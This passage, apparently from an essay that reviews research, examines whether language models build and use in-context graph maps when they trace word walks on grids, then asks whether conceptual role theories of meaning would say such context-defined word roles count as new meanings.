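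A signal for "grid" or "ring" also contains much less information than a map of the links between words. The new ring prompts contain no grid walk from which the model could learn the grid's links, and a single vector is unlikely to contain a separate list of neighbours for each word. The contrast might have changed because the ring's neighbours became less likely, or because the vector favoured words that grid walks visit often. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that steering was much less effective for individual links missing from the prompt.

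They conclude that the model infers structure and copies word pairs in parallel. It may do both, but copying and neighbour mixing can explain most of these results, and the steering result doesn't require the model to have a map of the geometry.

### Swapping the days of the week

A prompt can also state the new structure. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, gave models a list of the days of the week in a new order, told them that the normal order no longer applied, and asked which day came a certain number of steps after another. In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, they replaced the activation for the day in the question with the activation for a different day. When the question asked for the next day, the model then gave the day that followed the swapped-in day in the new order. This happened for all 42 ordered pairs of days they tried with each of two new orders.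 When the prompt used the ordinary calendar, the same swap produced the ordinary next day every time.

The swap changes which day the model looks up, and the prompt determines which order it uses. David and Fomin argue that the model therefore computes the answer from a map it builds on demand instead of retrieving it from a fixed store. The result rules out a lookup table in the weights, but not copying from the prompt. Each day's successor comes immediately after it in the list, so an induction circuit could answer the question.

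The model's mistakes also suggest that it isn't simply reading answers off a circle. When asked to answer without reasoning, it always got the next day in the new order right, but its accuracy was only 57% across questions that asked for one to six steps. Its accuracy for the ordinary calendar remained near 100%. If the model could read the new order off a circle, three steps should be little harder than one. When the prompt made it work through the order one step at a time, it got every answer right. David and Fomin acknowledge that their swap shows that the day's activation is a cause of the answer, but not that the circular geometry is responsible for the effect.

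### When exact pairs are rare

Copying works less well when the same link can appear as many different word pairs. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* uses hidden nodes that each produce one of four words at random. A grid of sixteen hidden nodes has 48 links, counting both directions, and each link can produce 4 × 4 = 16 word pairs, for a total of 768. In a walk of 2,048 words, each pair appears fewer than three times on average, compared with about 29 times in a 1,400-word walk on the ordinary sixteen-word grid.

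The experimenters also withheld some pairs completely. They measured how strongly Gemma-2-27B favoured words from neighbouring nodes over other words. From early to late in the context, this preference grew by 2.7 standard deviations for ordinary transitions and by 2.2 for the withheld pairs. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on having seen the exact pair, which is the strongest evidence here that the model can do more than repeat pairs.

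Looser copying could still explain this result, because the four words at each node are similar in meaning. A stricter experiment would give each node unrelated words, such as "apple", "phone", "rock" and "opera". The model would then have to work out from the walk alone that these words have the same neighbours.

Predictions that go beyond simple copying can also depend on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) examines hierarchical sequences, where what is likely to follow a word can depend on more than that word. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. Good performance on the hidden-node task therefore doesn't show that Gemma has a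 separate mechanism for learning graphs.

The hidden-node study measures a different kind of geometry, the straightness of the path that activations take from one word to the next, and doesn't test whether the model uses a map either. In middle layers the path became straighter as the context grew, even for the withheld pairs. On an ordinary 36-word grid, average straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to neighbouring words, but that figure is based on only five context lengths. Any two quantities that rise steadily with context would be highly correlated, and the experimenters didn't alter the path to see whether the predictions changed.

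## Can the model use the new roles in a different task?

A new meaning should carry over from one task to another, but in most of the experiments so far, models only had to continue the walk they were reading. Lepori and colleagues gave models other tasks.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model's map of the graph is flexibly deployable, meaning that it also plays a causal role in tasks other than the one that produced it. The model could be able to use the map while the walk continues, but the map could become inert, with no effect on the response, once the model has to do something else.

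### A short delay

The first experiment barely changes the task. Lepori and colleagues used the same four open models, grids and lines as when they measured the geometry, with two prompt formats. In one, the sequence began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the sequence was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, so a few formatting tokens came between the last word and the answer. They used 1,000 random placements of the words for each model and graph, and counted any valid neighbour as correct.

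The models reliably gave a valid word when the answer directly continued the sequence, but did poorly when the sequence was in the user's message. The Dirichlet energy and the correlation with distances on the graph were about the same in both formats, and if anything slightly better in the user's message, so a worse map can't explain the difference. Extending the context to 1,500 didn't help.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert after the delay. But a model that only copied word pairs would show the same pattern, so the model may not have used the map in either format. Induction heads search for earlier occurrences of the current token. When the answer comes immediately after the walk, that token is a word such as "apple". In the other format, it is a piece of formatting, so the model has to bring "apple" forward to that position before it can look up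 the word's neighbours.

### Two steps down

The second experiment, adaptive world modeling, requires more than a valid next word. After the walk, the prompt gives a few examples of a rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. Here is an item on the grid from earlier:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | bird | car | egg |
| Row 2 | house | milk | plane | opera |
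| Row 3 | box | sand | sun | mango |
| Row 4 | rock | math | code | phone |

The model sees a walk on this grid but not the grid itself. Then it sees six examples: apple → box, car → sun, egg → mango, house → rock, milk → math, and opera → phone. It then has to complete the pair that starts with "plane".

The rule is "two steps down", so the answer is "code". Someone could work this out from the walk without knowing which way is down. "Plane" is linked to both "milk" and "opera". The examples pair "milk" with "math" and "opera" with "phone", so the answer should be linked to both "math" and "phone", and only "code" is. "Code" never comes straight after "plane" in the walk, so repeating a word pair won't produce it.

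Repeating pairs does help with a one-step rule. On a line of 16 words, the rule "next word along" applies to 15 of them. The first word has only one neighbour, so guessing a neighbour always works. The other 14 have two neighbours each, so a guess works half the time. The expected score is

(1 + 14 × ½) / 15 ≈ 53%

The same strategy scores 52% on a line of 25 words, 33% on the sixteen-word grid and 31% on a grid of 25.

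All four models did poorly, with best scores of about 40% on the sixteen-word grid for both the one-step and the two-step rule. For the one-step rule, this is slightly better than picking a neighbour at random, but picking at random from only the neighbours not already used as answers in the ten examples would score about 59%.

For two steps, the models do only slightly better than they could by elimination. The six examples above use twelve different words and the question uses a thirteenth, which leaves only "bird", "sand" and "code". Choosing at random from these three gives 33%, as *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* points out for its own version of the task. A score of 40% is therefore weak evidence that a model has used the links at all.

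To check whether the models failed because they couldn't learn a rule from examples, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with an explicit list of each word's coordinates. Scores were much higher, and some models got more than 75% right on the sixteen-word grid with both rules. Those models could usually find and apply the rule once they had the layout.

### What happens to the map after the walk

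Lepori and colleagues also looked for the grid in the activations for the words in the examples. Linked words were farther apart there than in the walk, so the grid structure had weakened. They take this as evidence that the models weren't using the grid to learn the rule.

Neighbour mixing would also explain the weaker map. The words in an example such as "apple → box" aren't linked, so copying the preceding word no longer mixes in a neighbour. On this account, the walk doesn't give "apple" a new representation that the model can use in a different task.

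The new roles may also be hard to use because the model represents them in late layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that a model becomes less able to use its representation of a situation as that representation shifts to deeper layers. An attention head can read only what earlier layers have computed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the grid is clear after layer 26 of 32, so later words could use it in at most six layers. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the information available to earlier layers, through training or intervention, might partly solve this.

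Their evidence that the map is inert is indirect, because they measured accuracy and geometry but didn't alter any activations. A model could use its map and still get the answer wrong, perhaps by following the right links in the wrong direction.

### Reasoning models from 2025

In the third experiment, Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which reason in writing before they answer. Each prompt contained a 1,500-token walk on a grid or 1,500 pairs from a line. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at predicting the next word, so the short delay that caused the open models to fail doesn't stop every model.

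On adaptive world modeling, some models did fairly well with lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids, perhaps partly because there are more ways to go wrong on a grid. At most two words on a line are two steps from any given word, while six words on the grid above are two steps from "plane".

Both Gemini models got almost everything right when the prompt described the layout, so they had no trouble with the rule. They had more trouble working out a usable layout from the walk. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size, and a description counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, improved their scores but did not make them perfect.

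Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of written reasoning often hurt its performance, but switching reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes helped a great deal, especially at predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal representations instead of a faulty written argument, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to its activations.

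### Newer models and worked demonstrations

Those scores no longer reflect what models can do. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, from September 2026, tests GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on a two-step rule, with written reasoning switched off, or set to low for Gemini. The experimenters put up to 32 solved tasks before the question, each with its own walk, examples and correct answer. With 32 of these demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right.

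The model can't copy the answer from a demonstration, because every demonstration puts the words in new places. The words are all names of fruit, including cucumber, and the same ones recur. In a sample prompt, the rule maps "lime" to "cucumber" in the demonstration and to "fig" in the final task. To answer correctly, the model has to drop one context-defined meaning of "lime" and adopt another.

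Elimination explains some of the improvement. To measure how much, the experimenters shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the links but still shows which words are in use. Open Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters did nearly as well with the shuffled walk as with the real one. The newer closed models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk, so they must have been using the order of the words. Demonstrations also made them better at choosing among the three words that elimination leaves.

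The demonstrations seem to teach models how to use a walk. They helped much less when the experimenters removed the walks or the rule examples from them, or replaced the answers in those examples with random words. Demonstrations on differently shaped graphs helped too. The earlier failures may therefore have occurred partly because models didn't relate the examples to the walk. Lepori and colleagues had considered this possibility and put three sets of walks and examples before the question, all with the same words in the same places, but their open models still did poorly.

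### Do demonstrations put the map to use?

A probe could recover the links from the Qwen3 models' activations about equally well with and without demonstrations, but the demonstrations changed which directions in the activations encoded the links. In the final layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, the overlap between the directions with no demonstrations and with 16 was only 0.19, on a scale where 1 means identical. Between 16 and 32 demonstrations, it was 0.88. The proposed explanation is that the links move to directions that later computation can read more easily.

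Demonstrations also made the map clearer in the words of the final task's examples, where Lepori and colleagues had found it weakened. The preceding word can't supply this information because it isn't a neighbour. Induction heads might supply it by retrieving the words that followed "lime" in the walk. In the middle and later layers, the models did attend more to the walk, relative to the examples, just before answering.

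To test whether the models used the map, the experimenters repeatedly deleted its directions from the activations for the walk, and compared this with deleting random directions by the same amount. These are the typical reductions in the correct answer's probability for the 4-billion-parameter model on the sixteen-word grid, converted from the published changes in log-probability:

| Deleted | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
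|---|---|---|
| The map's directions | 11% | 10% |
| Random directions | 20% | 5% |

Without demonstrations, deleting the map did less damage than deleting something random. This result supports the claim that the map is largely inert in that setting, and it comes from the kind of intervention the original experiments lacked. With demonstrations, deleting the map did more damage. The gap between the two kinds of deletion shifted this way for all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the shift was statistically significant for 12.

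But deleting the map did about as much damage with demonstrations as without. The gap changed because random deletions became less harmful in all 15 combinations, whereas deleting the map became more harmful in only eight. Demonstrations may just have made the models' answers more robust to damage in general. However, a probe could still recover many of the links after 20 rounds of deletion, so the figures could understate how much the models relied on the map.

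The deletions were on open models, and the Qwen3 models among them owed much of their improvement to elimination. But the models that made the clearest use of the walk are closed, so the experimenters couldn't see whether they had a map. GPT-6.1-Terra can evidently apply a word's new role in a task other than continuing the walk, but it might do so by looking up links one at a time, as in the solution for "plane" above, which doesn't require a picture of the whole grid.

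### A representation that models do use

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They report that models build a structured representation from context, that its structure persists across contexts, and that it is central to the models' predictions.

Their main task is a reverse dictionary. The prompt gives some descriptions with the words they describe, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model has to supply "moon". The words come from a database of 1,854 everyday objects. Llama-3.1 70B got 75% right after one example and 88% after 24.

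Xu and colleagues looked for directions that the model's middle and late layers share when they represent these words. They found a subspace of about 1,180 dimensions, out of 8,192, and intervened on it in several ways:

- They gave the model the wrong description, then restored only the part of the activation that lay in the subspace. At the best layer, this recovered 98% of the correct word's lost log-probability. When they corrupted the descriptions or the words in the examples instead, restoring the subspace recovered up to 91% and 88%.
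- They kept only the subspace and deleted everything else. The model did nearly as well as before, except when they did this in the last few layers.
- They deleted the subspace. At the most sensitive layers, the correct word's typical probability fell to less than 37% of its original value, but performance didn't collapse, so the model probably has other routes to the answer.
- They took the difference between two words' activations under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace under another set, and added it there. The prediction shifted strongly from one word towards the other, almost as much as when they used a difference from the same set.

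This is much stronger causal evidence than anyone has for the grid. The controls were random subspaces of the same size, which are weak for the same reason as in the grid experiments. The transfer between sets of examples is harder to dismiss because it moved the prediction towards a particular word. The effects were weaker in smaller models, and in Qwen2.5 3B random subspaces often did as well or better.

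The two studies differ in ways that remove most of the apparent conflict:

| | Lepori and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the words' roles | A walk in the prompt | Training |
| What the prompt has to convey | The roles and the rule | Which task to do |
| What changes between contexts | The task | The examples, within one task |
| Intervention on activations | None | Several |

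In the reverse dictionary task, the examples show that the model should turn descriptions into words, but they don't need to define "moon", which keeps the meaning the model learned in training. The other four tasks also rely on what it learned in training about antonyms, the capitals of countries, and the locations of landmarks and national parks. In the grid task, by contrast, "plane" is above "sun" only because the prompt puts it there.

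"Context" also means different things in these studies. Xu and colleagues transferred activations between prompts that had different examples but set the same task, which shows that the representation is deployable, in the terms of Lepori and colleagues. To show that a new role is flexibly deployable, a model would have to learn it in one task and use the resulting representation in another. The findings are compatible because a model can be good at using familiar meanings in a task it has just learned from examples, but much worse at using roles it has also just learned.

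## Would a conceptual role theorist say that the model has adopted a new meaning?

"Apple" can change its meaning for a language model only if it already had a meaning for the model. Some philosophers and linguists deny that any word has meaning for a language model.

### Can a model learn meanings from text?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what someone intends to communicate by it, and they take that intention to concern something outside language. They imagine a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two English speakers, A and B, telegraphing each other from separate islands. Once it can predict B's replies well, it cuts the cable and poses as B. The octopus handles small talk well, but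 when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and just replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. When a bear chases A and A asks for help, with only a couple of sticks to use, the octopus has nothing to suggest.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early language model, the bear question, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, so useless answers are no longer a reliable sign that a system lacks contact with the world. Many current models have also learned from images, though, so they aren't quite in the octopus's position. The conceptual part of the argument is unaffected, because if meaning is a relation to something outside language, a system could give perfect answers and still lack meaning.

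Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus argument rests on the assumption that reference determines meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine" even though none could exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one. A country could make its stamps out of glass, or make them larger than a house for very large packages. Roughly, something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on the meanings of "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and changes when they change. For example, once credit cards existed, everyone knew that you could buy stamps with them.

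If meaning consists of such relations, whether a model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can settle the question by looking only at the model's architecture or training data. They think models can learn many of the relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as a physicist can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters for some words and not others.

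They also allow for categories that people put together on the spot. "Prime numbers or apples" seems arbitrary until you learn that Wilma is a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm, and that these are things to talk to her about. This gives some support to the idea of context-defined meanings, but the example relies on what we already know about apples. The graph tracing task places words at random to prevent such knowledge from helping.

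Much of the evidence for this argument concerns similarity, which is the main weakness in applying it to graph tracing. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies in which the distances between a model's vectors match people's judgements. In their 2024 introduction, Millière and Buckner note that conceptual role semantics traditionally also requires sensitivity to inferential and compositional relations between concepts, in something like a mental theory. They consider it debatable whether similarities between vectors are enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on whether the theory applies to models at all, because their patterns of inference don't resemble the processing it describes.

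For ordinary words, the evidence includes more than similarity. Piantadosi and Hill also mention models that answer factual questions and solve logic problems that weren't in their training data. A model that can do this with "apple" has at least some of the word's inferential role. For the new use of "apple" on the grid, the evidence is mostly a map of distances and a next-word score, so the objection is much more serious there.

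### Could the model borrow a new reference?

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Mandelkern and Linzen defend models differently. They accept that reference matters, but argue that a model's words can get their reference from the community it learned them from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from that paper in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. In fact, Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. She has still said something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text likewise consists of words with a history of meaningful use.

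Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so isn't using it to refer to the emperor. In their view, models have no such intentions, so their words mean nothing. Other philosophers think models don't need these intentions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe Koch's proposal that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because engineers build models to continue past patterns of use. They also describe Pepp's view that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a reference.

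If borrowing works, it gives "apple" its old reference to apples. A new reference has to come from someone who starts using the word differently, as the aardvark's owner did. When a user announces a phone called strawberry, the model could borrow the new reference from that user. In graph tracing, the model has nobody to borrow a new reference from, because a program picks "apple" from a list and the prompt never uses it to refer to a position on a grid. So someone who relies on borrowed reference should say that "apple" still refers to apples, if it refers to anything.

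A model might also start a new use itself. Millière and Buckner describe models that seem able to invent names, for example for parts of a picture they have made out of text characters. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem, and borrowing can't easily explain it. But a model that continues a walk isn't naming anything.

### Is "comes next to" an inferential role?

A conceptual role theorist can set reference aside and reasonably argue that the grid gives "apple" a new role of the right kind. Once the model has learned the links, "apple" licenses the prediction that "bird" or "house" will come next and that "opera" won't. These predictions were not available before the walk, and they affect what the model writes. Sellars's comparison with chess also fits, since the links limit where the walk may go from "apple", just as the rules of chess limit where a bishop may go.

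But these are predictions about words. Anyone who knows that "u" nearly always follows "q" in English spelling can predict the next letter, but this doesn't give "q" a meaning. Similarly, when we predict that "bird" will come next, we are only talking about the word "apple", whereas when we infer from "There is an apple on the table" that there is a fruit on the table, we use the word to talk about something.

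A step on the grid must be something other than an inference, such as a permitted move in a game. If steps were inferences, "bird" would follow from "apple", and "apple" would follow from "bird" because every link works in both directions. If we could chain these inferences, every word on the grid would follow from every other, just as every sentence follows from every other in a language with "tonk". All sixteen words would then have the same inferential role.

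A walk also contains no claims, so no one can deny or justify a step in it, and "apple" doesn't combine with "bird" to make a phrase with its own role. Brandom's *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* starts from the difference between what someone says and what they are talking about, but this distinction doesn't apply to anything in a walk.

The two-step task that Lepori and colleagues designed is a better candidate. To work out that "code" is two steps down from "plane", a solver can use the links and the rule in the examples as premises and reach a conclusion that is right or wrong. A model can reason about adjacency, as a person can reason about the stops on a bus route, even though adjacency isn't itself an inferential role. A model has given "plane" a new role in reasoning only if it reasons this way, which continuing a walk doesn't require.

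*Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2026) builds on the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between representing something by playing a part in inference and by tracking the environment. Llama-3.1-8B's activations clearly track the walk, but nothing in the basic task shows that they play a part in inference.

### How much can a position on the grid determine?

Even if we count a word's position on the graph as a role, it may not be enough to distinguish that word from the others. A symmetry of the grid is a way of moving the words around that leaves the pattern of links unchanged. The four-by-four grid has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and four reflections. If a symmetry moves one position to another, the two have exactly the same place in the structure. The sixteen positions therefore fall into only three types:

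| Type | Words | Neighbours of each word |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | apple, egg, rock, phone | Two edge words |
| Edge | bird, car, house, opera, box, mango, math, code | One corner word, one edge word, one centre word |
| Centre | milk, plane, sand, sun | Two edge words, two centre words |

If a word's meaning were just its place in this structure, "apple" and "phone" would be synonyms, and the sixteen words would share three meanings. On a ring, a rotation can move any word to any other word's position, so all the words would be synonyms.

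The model learns more than this, because it predicts "bird" after "apple" and "code" after "phone". There are about 21 trillion ways to place sixteen words on the grid, or 2.6 trillion if we count rotated and mirrored versions as the same, and all of these arrangements have the same structure. The model learns from the walk which arrangement it is in, and nobody could work that out from the structure alone.

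Rudolf Carnap discussed a similar problem in 1928. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes his example of a railway map that shows the stations and lines but no names. You could try to identify the stations by finding the junctions where the most lines meet, then counting the stations between each junction and the next. If two stations still had identical connections, Carnap proposed bringing in other relations until one distinguished them. He thought that if no scientific relation could do so, science could not distinguish them at all.

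A real railway network is irregular enough that its connections usually suffice to identify each station, and a natural language seems to be similar. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Lample and colleagues, who aligned the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words had the same meaning. This could hardly work if the vocabulary were as symmetrical as a grid. The symmetry argument is therefore mainly an objection to treating a small, regular graph as a source of meanings, and it doesn't refute conceptual role semantics as a whole.

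Even the physics example has a symmetry if we consider only one law. Force equals mass times acceleration, but it also equals acceleration times mass, so we need other laws and ways of measuring to determine which of the two is mass.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a more general problem for Bertrand Russell's view that our knowledge of the physical world is knowledge of its structure. Given any sixteen teaspoons, we can list 24 pairs that match the links of the grid and call the teaspoons in each pair "related". So if we claim only that some relation arranges sixteen things in a grid, we have said little more than that there are sixteen things. As Bueno and Meier put it, any structure will fit, provided there are enough objects.

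The same is true of a model's activations, since any sixteen vectors form a grid under some relation, even before the model has read the prompt. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying the relation, distance, and deciding in advance which vector belongs to which word. Linked words could then turn out to be close together or far apart, depending on the model. Bueno and Meier answer Newman similarly, by requiring the relations to be real physical ones that people can experience, an idea they take from Carnap.

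Specifying the relation makes the match informative but doesn't make it a representation. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a match in structure counts as a representation only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. Williams also warns that a system's states may match one structure merely because they match another that explains its behaviour more directly. Here, the map may resemble the graph only because it reflects which words have appeared next to each other in the prompt.

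Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a related argument against Piantadosi and Hill. They grant for the sake of argument that the rules for "and" determine its meaning and that a model follows them. But an electronic component called an AND gate follows the same pattern, since its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and it needn't represent anything. The pattern also doesn't determine which logical word it would express. The gate computes "and" if 1 stands for "true", but it computes "or" if 0 stands for "true", because its output is 0 whenever at least one input is 0.

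Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that "and" means conjunction only if it connects sentences that already have meaning. A defender of models can agree and point out that a model's "and" connects sentences whose words have rich roles of their own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this because they think the model's sentences are meaningless, but that depends on their separate argument about intentions. The comparison with the gate therefore adds little to their case against ordinary words having meaning in models, though it is much stronger against the grid, where there are no sentences to connect.

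### What breaks the symmetry

The natural reply, which is Carnap's, is that "apple" has many relations besides its two links on the grid, and some of them, such as its close association with "pear" and "orchard", distinguish it from "phone". A few such facts are enough to settle which word belongs at each position. If we know the position of "apple", the only uncertainty left is a reflection that swaps "bird" with "house" and the other words on either side of the diagonal. The position of "bird" alone would settle all the others, because every rotation or reflection moves an edge word.

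However, these other relations come from the word's pretrained meaning. If the context-defined meaning completely replaced it, "apple" and "phone" would differ only in being different tokens. That difference would be enough for a circuit that copies word pairs, but it isn't a difference in meaning. A theorist who claims that the words on the grid have sixteen distinct meanings therefore has to accept that they keep much of their old ones. "Apple" would then have gained a new connection, as it does for someone who learns that apple pips can release cyanide.

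### Harman, Block and Brandom

Harman could most easily accept that the model has adopted a new meaning. The words' new use has nothing to do with perception, but for Harman the same may be true of "quark". A model that solves the two-step task could be using "plane" as a temporary name for a position, like a symbol in Harman's private notation. It probably already has the concept of a position, since several models did well when the prompt simply listed the coordinates.

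Harman should probably say that Llama does not adopt a new meaning for "apple" when it continues a walk. The model can do this without thinking about positions, so there need be no thought about them for "apple" to help express. The strongest candidate for adopting new meanings is GPT-6.1-Terra, which used the order of the words in the walk to solve two-step problems after worked demonstrations. Even there, Harman would want to know whether the model worked with the positions or found the answer in some other way.

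Block's internal factor is harder to apply. As Millière and Buckner note in their 2026 survey, Block describes roles that run from sensory input to behaviour, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense. If the tokens a model reads count as input and the tokens it writes count as behaviour, the walk has changed the role of "apple" a little, because the model now responds to the word differently. Since Block treats change of meaning as a matter of degree, he could say that the word's narrow meaning has changed a little too.

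But this is a weak conclusion, because almost anything a model reads would have a similar effect. Nobody has shown that "apple" takes on its new role as fully as "chair" does for the newcomer in Block's town who has stopped translating. In the closest test, which shuffled the days of the week, the calendar order remained the most prominent pattern in the activations. Block should therefore say that the walk adds a little to the internal role of "apple" and gives no reason to think its reference has changed.

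Brandom's version of the theory most clearly implies that the model has not adopted a new meaning. If Llama writes "opera" after "apple", the researchers count it as an error by their own standard, but the model has made no claim that it might have to defend or withdraw.

Philosophers disagree about whether models could ever meet Brandom's conditions. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) explores his theory as an alternative to explaining models by the distribution of words. Gubelmann argues that models' words have meaning because training on human feedback brings the models into practices governed by norms. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that Brandom's theory requires an agent who can give and ask for reasons, make commitments and be held responsible. On this view, people use models in their linguistic practices,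 but the models don't take part in them.

The requirement of responsibility is the stronger part of this reply. Current chatbots readily give reasons when challenged, and can ask for them too, but it is much less clear what it would mean to hold a chatbot to a commitment after the conversation has ended. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) offers a compromise in which models produce candidate moves and people decide what standing those moves have. If that is right, "strawberry" could come to mean a phone in a conversation because the user treats the model's sentences as claims about the phone. Measurements of the model's activations would then be mostly irrelevant to whether the word's meaning had changed.

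"Temporary label" describes the behaviour in graph tracing better than "new meaning". The model needs to track which words are linked, but any other sixteen words would serve equally well, and little else follows from their new use. The label becomes more like a meaning when a model can reason with it, as in the two-step task. A stated redefinition is a better candidate still. When a prompt redefines the word for "programmer" to mean "apple", the word can take over a role that the model has already learned, with all its connections to ripeness, trees and eating. Harman and Block could both call that a new meaning if the model drew the right conclusions and stopped drawing the old ones where they no longer applied. Brandom would still ask who was keeping track of the commitments that come with using the word.
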